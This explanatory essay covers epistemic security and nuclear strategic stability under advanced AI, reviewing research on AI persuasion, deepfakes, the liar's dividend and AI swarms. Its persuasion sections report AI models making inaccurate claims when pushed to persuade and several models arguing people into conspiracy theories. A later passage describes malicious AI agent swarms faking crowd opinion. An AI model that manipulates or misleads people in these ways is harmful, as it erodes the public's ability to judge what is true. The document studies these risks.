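# Transformative AI, epistemic security and strategic stability as long-term policy problems

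## What do epistemic security and strategic stability mean?

Epistemic security is a society's ability to protect the ways people produce, distribute, assess and use reliable information. Strategic stability is a condition in which rival armed states have little incentive to attack first or to race for more arms. Advanced AI could weaken either one without any AI system seizing power. The two belong together because both concern whether societies and states can avoid disaster by judging their situation correctly. A public that cannot tell a real warning from a fake one will respond badly to a pandemic, and a government that misreads a rival's forces or intentions may start an unnecessary war.

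Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The definition depends on effects, so a system that let a country run most of its research and industry with very few people would qualify whether or not it reasoned as people do. No system in use in 2026 has had effects of that size, so applying evidence about today's systems to transformative AI requires extrapolation. Two more terms describe how long the harm might last. Lock-in is a situation that becomes very hard to reverse, and an existential risk factor is something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) but is not itself such a catastrophe.

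Investment in AI data centres now exceeds $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the wartime Manhattan Project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which records a February meeting of more than 60 specialists. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, reports that AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, now outperform highly skilled hackers. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, find that AI contributes to the development and operation of many nuclear command systems, though they assume that it mainly does supporting work such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. In September 2025 Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear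 Command and Control* that even the most advanced language models were too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. His judgment concerns the models of that year, and judgments of what AI cannot do go out of date quickly.

### Epistemic security

Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, defined epistemic security by the production, distribution and assessment of reliable information. They wanted to know whether a democracy can decide in time and act together in a crisis, so the use of information belongs as the last step after these three.

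A pandemic shows how the chain works. Hospitals and laboratories produce information by counting cases, studying the virus and testing treatments. Health agencies, newspapers and online platforms distribute the results. Someone who reads that a drug works then has to assess the claim, and since hardly anyone can check a clinical trial, this mostly means deciding whom to trust. Finally, people use their conclusions to decide whether to stay at home or take the vaccine, and governments use theirs to decide whether to close schools. This last step requires many people to act together. If half the public thinks the virus is harmless, the other half's caution is much less effective.

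COVID-19 damaged the chain at several points. According to *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, an account by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) of its 2020 study, false claims about cures, face coverings and the origin of the virus made a unified response harder. So did the silencing of important sources, which stopped good information from spreading. The volume of information was also a problem. When people have little attention to spare, an essential message may never reach those who need it, and publishers face a choice between what is true and what gets noticed.

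Assessment is the link that technology can most easily exploit. In the 2022 article *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger explains that people short of time rely on shortcuts: they lean towards a claim if many others, or people close to them, seem to believe it. These shortcuts work well enough in ordinary life, but automated accounts can make a fringe opinion look popular, and a deepfake (fabricated video or audio of a real person) can exploit the audience's trust in that person. Once people know that fakes are common, a guilty person can also benefit by calling true evidence fake, which is known as the liar's dividend. One proposed remedy is provenance, a verifiable record of where a piece of content came from and how it was altered.

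None of this requires AI, as two British cases show. In 2019, rumours on WhatsApp led Metro Bank customers to withdraw money although the bank was solvent. A real fall in its share price had given the rumours some credibility. In 2024, officials were slow to release information after a violent attack in Southport, and invented stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime and contributed to riots. Seger uses both cases to argue that information is critical infrastructure in an emergency, like power and water. The bank's customers assessed a claim badly, while in Southport the problem began earlier, because reliable information arrived too late to compete with the false stories.

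Epistemic security is also different from agreement. A government that silences its critics may produce a public with uniform beliefs and no way to discover that they are wrong. Plentiful knowledge does not guarantee epistemic security either. Seger grants that good information is easier to make available than ever before, and counts this as a real gain in security, but she worries about people's ability to tell it apart from the rest. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) describes epistemic security as a society's collective ability to "yield and deal in" trustworthy information, which is broader than the 2020 definition. A country with few laboratories and little journalism might protect them from every threat and still know too little to manage an epidemic.

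The level of epistemic security a society needs depends on the challenges it faces, and Seger (2023) argues in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) that the required level is rising. There is no settled measure of the actual level. The 2020 study used workshops to work through six imagined crises, and a follow-up in September 2025 brought together 30 experts to work through four more. Such exercises are good at tracing how a failure in one place could cause another elsewhere, but they don't estimate how often this would happen. Seger says earlier exercises anticipated the communication failures of COVID-19 and dynamics like those in Southport, but that is the organisers' assessment of their own method.

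One of Seger's imagined cases connects epistemic security to strategic stability. A text message warns of a likely nuclear strike on the nearest large city. The news has reported tension between nuclear powers for months, so the warning is credible, but someone could also plausibly have faked it. She points out that the recipient has no real way of knowing whether it is true. If it is, people may die because they reasonably doubted it.

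### Strategic stability

Strategists have argued over the meaning of strategic stability for decades, and Ford (2013), in *Anything But Simple*, observed that it has no generally agreed definition. A common narrow definition covers incentives to strike first during a confrontation (crisis stability) and incentives to build up forces in peacetime (arms-race stability). *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) attributes this definition to Edward Warner and links it closely to a joint US-Soviet statement.

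Shanahan, following the nuclear scholar James Acton, lists two wider definitions of strategic stability: the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and a world or region in which states live in peace and harmony. The choice of definition affects how one classifies real events. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, and both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. Stability failed that month under the first wider definition, but it may have held under the narrow one if neither side had reason to use a nuclear weapon first. The narrow definition is more useful for studying AI because it concerns incentives that a new technology could change.

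Stability of this kind rests on deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than it could gain. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the likelihood of nuclear retaliation would restrain an attacker. William Borden, his contemporary at Yale, wanted to use atomic weapons at the outset of a war to disarm the enemy's nuclear forces. Strategists now call this a counterforce strike, an attack on a rival's weapons and command system meant to prevent or limit retaliation, and Brodie's argument holds only as long as such a strike cannot succeed.

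A state therefore needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers are the hardest weapons to destroy because they are hard to find. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate them reliably would undermine a state's confidence that it could retaliate. The Federation of American Scientists describes the resulting pressure as a choice between using the weapons and losing them.

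Nuclear weapons that survive an attack can be used only if orders reach them. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the systems that warn of attack and carry decisions and orders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them. Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, networks, bases or weapons between nuclear and conventional forces. Russia's Oreshnik missile is an example because it can carry either kind of warhead. Russia has fired it at Ukraine with conventional warheads, but an opponent who sees one in flight cannot tell from the missile's type what it carries.

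Some states prepare to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before it lands. This makes them less dependent on weapons that can survive an attack, because their missiles leave the silos before they can be destroyed. But leaders may have only minutes to decide, and must rely on evidence that could be wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is especially dangerous under such pressure.

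### A worked example of crisis stability

Suppose a leader in a confrontation has two choices, to strike now or to wait. Striking first brings an expected loss F, mostly from whatever retaliation the rival can still manage. Being struck first brings a larger loss S. Let q be the chance that the rival attacks if the leader waits, and assume that waiting costs nothing if no attack comes. The expected loss from waiting is then q × S. Striking looks better when

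q × S > F, which is the same as q > F/S.

If S is 100 and F is 80, the leader gains by striking only if the chance of a rival attack exceeds 0.8, so even a very frightened leader will usually wait. If better means of finding and destroying the rival's weapons then cut F to 30, the threshold drops to 0.3. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 0.5 expects to lose 50 by waiting. Striking would have lost 80 before the change but now loses only 30, so the leader does better to strike, even though the rival is no more hostile and the estimated chance of attack is the same.

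The effect can reinforce itself. The rival knows that its weapons are now vulnerable and that the leader has more reason to attack, so it has more reason to attack first, and the leader must raise q in turn. A secure second-strike capability breaks this loop by pushing F up towards S. Once F equals S, the threshold is 1, and striking first is never the better choice, however strong the fear of attack. Launch on warning also raises the F that an attacker faces, but by making the defender depend on its sensors.

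F, S and q are all the leader's beliefs, so the decision depends on the leader's judgment. Suppose the true chance of attack is 0.1 and a false alarm persuades the leader that it is 0.4. This mistake is harmless if the threshold is 0.8, but it starts a war if the threshold is 0.3. An error about F can be as bad. A leader who expects losses of 30 from a first strike, when the true figure is 80, will attack at q = 0.5 and suffer far more than the 50 expected from waiting.

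The numbers are only illustrative, and the model leaves a good deal out. Real leaders can also call the rival, disperse their forces or back down, and many would recoil from starting a nuclear war whatever the calculation showed. The model also covers only the fear of an attack in the present crisis, not preventive attacks, which a state launches because it expects the rival to be stronger later.

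A step that improves crisis stability by making a first strike less attractive can weaken arms-race stability by provoking a build-up. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China may now keep a small number of warheads, perhaps up to 34, with its operational forces. They judge that this, together with an early-warning system under development, would strengthen China's second-strike capability. In the terms of the example, China is raising the F of anyone who might attack it. But American advocates of a larger arsenal cite China's new deployments as a reason for the United States to deploy more warheads.

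### The nuclear setting in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook.

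| Warheads, January 2026 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Total, including retired warheads | 12,187 |
| In military stockpiles for potential use | 9,745 |
| Deployed on missiles and aircraft | 4,012 |
| On high alert on ballistic missiles | 2,100 to 2,200 |

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year, partly because analysts revised their estimate of Russian forces. The two countries hold about 83 per cent of the usable stockpile and nearly all the warheads on high alert.

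The three largest nuclear powers are all modernising their arsenals. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, its missile submarines and its B-2A bombers, though the new Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original projected cost. Russia has nearly finished replacing its Soviet-era strategic weapons, but its heavy Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule and has failed far more tests than it has passed. China's arsenal is growing faster than any other. SIPRI puts it at around 620 warheads, up from about 600 a year earlier. Even if it reached 1,000 by 2030, it would be only about a quarter the size of either the Russian or the American stockpile.

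New START, the 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear arms, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Kristensen and Korda had used the treaty's official declarations, but outside analysts no longer have that source of data on the two largest arsenals. Britain has stopped publishing the size of its arsenal, and France announced in March 2026 that it would do the same. Korda also warns that as some nuclear-armed states become more authoritarian, one can no longer assume that their leaders will receive accurate data in a nuclear crisis.

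## Can AI persuade people better than people can?

AI can persuade people better than humans can in written conversation, at least in the short term and with people who have agreed to take part. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, AI models changed participants' opinions more than debating champions and professional fundraisers did. The size of the threat to a society's epistemic security is less clear, because the effects fade and few people may choose to spend ten minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot.

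According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants found AI and human communicators equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour. Those experiments used older systems. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) later found that messages written by language models changed opinions even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban.

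Newer experiments mostly use conversation and share a basic design. A participant rates agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discusses it with an AI instructed to argue for one side, and rates it again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so an effect of 10 points means that agreement shifted by 10 points on average, not that a tenth of the participants changed sides. This evidence concerns persuasion by argument, not fabricated recordings or fake crowds.

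### Where the persuasive power comes from

Larger models might argue better. Developers might also train a model specifically to persuade, or give it personal details about its audience. A model can produce many factual claims very quickly, and it can hold separate conversations with a million people at low cost.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from very small open-source ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

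| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Training for persuasion, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Personal details about the participant | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but differences in later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, which OpenAI had given different later training, were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. That is more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

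The most successful training method for persuasion used a reward model, a second AI that scores the first one's draft replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive system that isn't subject to any company's safeguards.

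Microtargeting, which means fitting a message to a person or group, did surprisingly little to make AI more persuasive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) notes that most scholars accept its power, but when Hackenburg's team gave models the participants' prior views and demographic details, the gain never exceeded one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. One reason for caution is that a chatbot without personal data still responds to what the participant says, so even the untailored conversations contained some tailoring.

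Argyle's team also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with the first row of the table. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were far larger and probably give the better estimate. Even in those experiments, a single 200-word message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

The best predictor of persuasion was the density of factual claims. Models told to use facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation between conditions. This is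 a correlation, so some of it may reflect other things that changed along with the number of claims.

The team used an AI with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and judged 81 per cent accurate. They also compared a sample of the AI's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Claims were less accurate when the models were more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts in its arguments, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

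Lying does not appear to make AI more persuasive. Telling a large Llama model to invent information led it to make more false claims but did not significantly increase its persuasiveness. False claims seem instead to be a by-product of making a model produce as many claims as possible. This is only mildly reassuring, because the audience still hears them.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

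If persuasion depends on the number of claims, an AI should beat even expert humans, because no human can recall and type facts as quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue for, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The other groups were random members of the public, the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations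 each over their careers.

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the human groups. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

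During about eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's views, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They then made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage over the debaters came mostly from the volume of its writing. Debaters took around 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it tied with the coached debaters. The chat format also favored the AI, because the platform disabled copying and pasting and humans could not type while they waited for a reply. Canvassers who could paste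 in prepared answers or talk to people in person might do better than these results suggest. Friends might also do better, since everyone in the experiments was talking to a stranger.

Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The assessment step in Seger's chain more or less failed in these conversations.

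People give up nothing when they report an opinion on a slider, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The amounts were very small, and the ratio may not be the same for a monthly direct debit.

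Getting people to act also seems to work differently from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026), AI models asked UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The AI versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Arguing the issue with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause, so a campaign might gain more from using AI to mobilise its supporters than to convert its opponents. Studies that measure only opinions would not detect this.

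### Correcting false beliefs and spreading them

The same ability can make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with an AI substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Earlier corrections had barely changed committed believers' minds. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they repeated the experiment with 2,193 US adults, removing possible causes of the effect one at a time.

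Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then discussed it with a model that argued against it. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale in the first study and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second. In a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, belief changed by only 1.4 points. In the second study, 23 per cent of those who had leaned towards belief ended up leaning against it, so most people still believed, but less confidently.

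The effect persisted under almost every variation the researchers tested. Announcing the AI's aim in advance, presenting the exchange as a debate or halving the length of the replies made no detectable difference. A single tailored message produced about 79 per cent of the full effect. But when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The comparisons could reliably detect only differences of more than half the full effect, so tone or apparent neutrality may still contribute something. Facts clearly account for most of the effect, which fits the results on political issues.

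Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, have since applied the method to events still in progress. This case is harder because the AI has fewer established facts to supply, and it is the one that matters in an emergency.

AI can also argue people into conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI talk with 3,996 Americans and argue for or against a conspiracy theory each was unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had nearly the same effects. Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative than the one that argued against them, and its arguments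 as stronger.

Truth still had some advantages. Arguments against a theory were more likely than arguments for it to produce very large changes of mind. They also cut the share of participants willing to post in favour of the theory by about 24 percentage points, while arguments for it had little effect on what people were willing to post. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level, but participants were also told that the first AI had misled them. People who meet a manipulative chatbot in ordinary life will rarely be told this.

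A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the promoting effect by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, and left the debunking effect almost intact. The remaining promoting effect came largely from true statements chosen to mislead, which fact-checkers will find hard to catch. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and lowered belief by 14 points, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised it by between 16 and 23. Developers can evidently build a model that favours the truth, but someone who trains a small open-source model for propaganda has no reason to do so.

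### From the laboratory to an election

During the 2024 US presidential campaign, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, but the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect", though much bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The team also ran experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Nature Asia (2025) reports that in all three countries the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told the models to be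 truthful.

These participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them and had agreed to listen, whereas voters in a real campaign can leave the chat. The most effective conversations in the contest with expert humans lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a campaign would struggle to keep people talking that long without paying them.

Attention also limits how much money AI can save. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with AI and $100 by traditional methods. That is a substantial saving, roughly a quarter to a half, but mass persuasion would still be far from free. Although generating the text costs almost nothing, the campaign still has to get people to read it.

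The effects of persuasion also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants from the contest with expert humans, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared.

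Suppose a campaign gets one voter in twenty to have such a conversation. A 12.9-point effect on those people would move average opinion among all voters by about 0.6 points. If only 1.9 points remained on polling day, the average would move by about 0.1. The change in votes would probably be smaller than the change in opinion, but it could still decide a very close election. The effects of conversations in the last week would have less time to fade. Repeated conversations might also build on one another, but the experiments did not test this.

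Opposing campaigns can use the same tools, so much of the effect should cancel out as long as both sides have access to equally good systems and reach the same voters. A campaign can also try to discredit its opponent's AI system. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. Even if the effects cancelled out, the companies that supply the models would still have power, because they can decide which positions their systems will argue for.

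Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They addressed claims that AI would increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation. In their view, more false content does little harm if nobody looks at it. Higher quality may conflict with a propagandist's other aims, such as seeming authentic, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the argument, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*. Personalised messages still need a way to reach their targets, and most recipients ignore them. *Misinformation reloaded?* also called it unproven that AI would make content more persuasive.

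Later evidence supports their claims about personalisation and attention, but their view of persuasiveness is out of date. AI is now more persuasive than skilled humans in text, and studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-written weakens it. Their case now depends on people's unwillingness to listen, which may be changing because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and nobody has to pay for their attention.

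The 2024 elections fit the sceptical view. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not occur and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Their conclusion covers the models and campaign methods of that year. Hackenburg and colleagues note that by 2026, political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. One source they cite is a case study by a firm called Convos of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. These reports show that campaigns use the technology, but not how many votes it wins. To measure that, a campaign would have to withhold the AI from a random group of voters and compare how the two groups voted.

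## What happens when fabricated evidence is cheap?

When evidence is cheap to fabricate, people believe false evidence and stop believing true evidence. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites a $25 million theft in which a finance worker paid out after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. Doubt caused the harm in Gabon, where an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped to spur a failed military coup, according to *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024).

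### How far a video should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose there is a rumour that soldiers have fired on a crowd, and one in ten such rumours is true. This 10 per cent is the prior probability, or how likely the event is before anyone has seen evidence. If soldiers did fire, genuine footage appears half the time. If they didn't, someone posts convincing fake footage 1 per cent of the time.

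Out of 1,000 such rumours, 100 are true and produce 50 genuine videos. The other 900 are false and produce 9 fakes. Someone who sees a video is therefore looking at one of 59, of which 50 are genuine, and should believe the rumour with a probability of about 85 per cent. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(event | footage) = P(footage | event) × P(event) / P(footage)

= (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85

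Now suppose fakes become so cheap that one appears in 20 per cent of the false cases.

| Out of 1,000 rumours | Fakes in 1% of false cases | Fakes in 20% of false cases |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine videos | 50 | 50 |
| Fake videos | 9 | 180 |
| Chance that a given video is genuine | 85% | 22% |

The genuine videos are as good as before, but they are now much weaker evidence. Footage used to be 50 times as likely to appear if the event had happened as if it had not, and now it is only 2.5 times as likely. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes a similar argument about scientific results, because AI can generate convincing ones at almost no cost, whether or not they are true.

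Both harms follow from the table. Viewers who haven't noticed that fakes have become common will be 85 per cent sure of footage when they should be 22 per cent sure. Those who have noticed will doubt the 50 genuine videos along with the fakes, and their reasoning will be sound. If fakes are still rare but people have heard a great deal about them, they may overcorrect and be only 22 per cent sure when they should be 85 per cent sure. A guilty person who hopes to benefit from a liar's dividend wants the public to make this error.

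### Spotting fakes by eye, by ear and by software

The example assumes that viewers can't tell a fake by looking at it, which is now nearly true for short, silent clips. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent models to generate videos of people speaking in public, and mixed them with real ones. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, identified 52.6 per cent of the fakes and 76 per cent of the real videos. They had identified 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the fakes in two older collections. If half of all clips were fake, only about 62 per cent of the clips these viewers judged to be real would be real.

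The fakes that were hardest to spot came from LTX 2.3, an open-source model that started from the first frame of a real video. Viewers called these clips fake 25.2 per cent of the time and genuine videos fake 24 per cent of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart. The clips were silent and lasted five seconds, and longer ones would give viewers more clues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that content combining video, audio and text seems easier to detect than text or audio alone. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies of still images of faces and found that untrained people often do little better than chance on high-quality fakes.

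Müller and Choong used an online game in which 1,768 players judged whether voice recordings were real, and compared the results with those from a similar 2021 game.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake recordings that players identified | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real recordings that players identified | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Accuracy of detection software | 95.5% | 94.5% |

They conclude that people have come to distrust real speech but are no worse at detecting fakes. Another reading is that the fakes improved and players maintained their score only by calling more recordings fake. Players caught only 61.3 per cent of the fakes from commercial systems, which supports this second reading. The sample was also self-selected, and many of the real recordings came from collections that did not exist in 2021. Still, on either reading, people dismiss more genuine evidence as fake.

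Software did much better than people on audio, though the researchers tested their own detector and Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices. Software did badly on the new videos. Shykula and colleagues measured how often a detector rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Nine detectors scored between 76 and 94 per cent on an older collection and between 44 and 70 per cent on the new one.

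Old training data explains much of this failure. When the team retrained the best detector on videos from one open-source generator, the detector scored at least 93 per cent on three of the four commercial generators, none of which it had trained on. Training it on a different open-source generator hardly helped, and training it on a third made it slightly worse overall. Detectors can probably catch up with any given generation of fakes, but nobody can be sure in advance that a detector will work on the next.

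When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more genuine recordings than fake ones. Suppose one recording in a hundred is fake and the detector misclassifies 5.5 per cent of both fake and genuine recordings. Out of 10,000 recordings, it would correctly flag about 95 fakes and wrongly flag about 545 genuine recordings, so about one flagged recording in seven would be fake. Anyone who wanted to discredit one of those genuine recordings could point to the flag. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), people increasingly use detection results this way.

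### Does it pay to cry fake?

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2019 for the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. Politicians had already tried this tactic. In 2017 the Spanish foreign minister responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos, and an American mayor called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes" although experts had confirmed them.

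Schiff and colleagues tested whether politicians benefit from calling real scandals fake, in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read a transcript or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed that the story was fake. One version of the claim stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents.

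Both versions worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations, which political psychologists regard as a medium-sized effect. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of participants said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 per cent when the politician called the report fake. Independents and even supporters of the other party became more favourable to the politician.

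The claims failed against video in three of four tests. They worked only in November 2022, in the version that blamed opponents. That test took place just after an election, and more participants had heard of deepfakes by then. One experiment can't show which of these factors mattered, or whether the result was a fluke.

In the written results, a claim of misinformation beat an apology by 0.1 standard deviations, but its lead over a plain denial was too small to distinguish from chance. Politicians have always been able to deny things, so some or all of the dividend may have nothing to do with deepfakes. The claims also did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, although a single exposure is a weak test of that.

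*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment run in early 2024, before convincing AI video became widely available. The 182 participants in Germany, mostly students, watched real footage of an American state politician slurring through a speech and were told that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false statement rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more likely to think that someone had manipulated the video.

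That result doesn't establish a liar's dividend for denying video, because the experiment compared denial with an apology, which confirms the scandal. Without a group that read no response, it can't separate the benefit of lying from the harm of confessing. Changed beliefs about the video accounted for only 0.2 of the 1.2 points. The evidence is still stronger that denial was ineffective against genuine video in 2021 and 2022, but nobody has rerun those experiments on a public that has lived with convincing fakes for several years.

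In court, falsely claiming that evidence was fabricated may have procedural value for the person making the claim, even if the judges end up rejecting it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a military commander before the International Criminal Court who says that someone cloned his voice in a recording of an unlawful order.

### Crowds of invented people

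The apparent opinion of a crowd is a form of evidence, just as a recording is, and AI can now fabricate it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal, adapt as they go and operate across several platforms with little human supervision.

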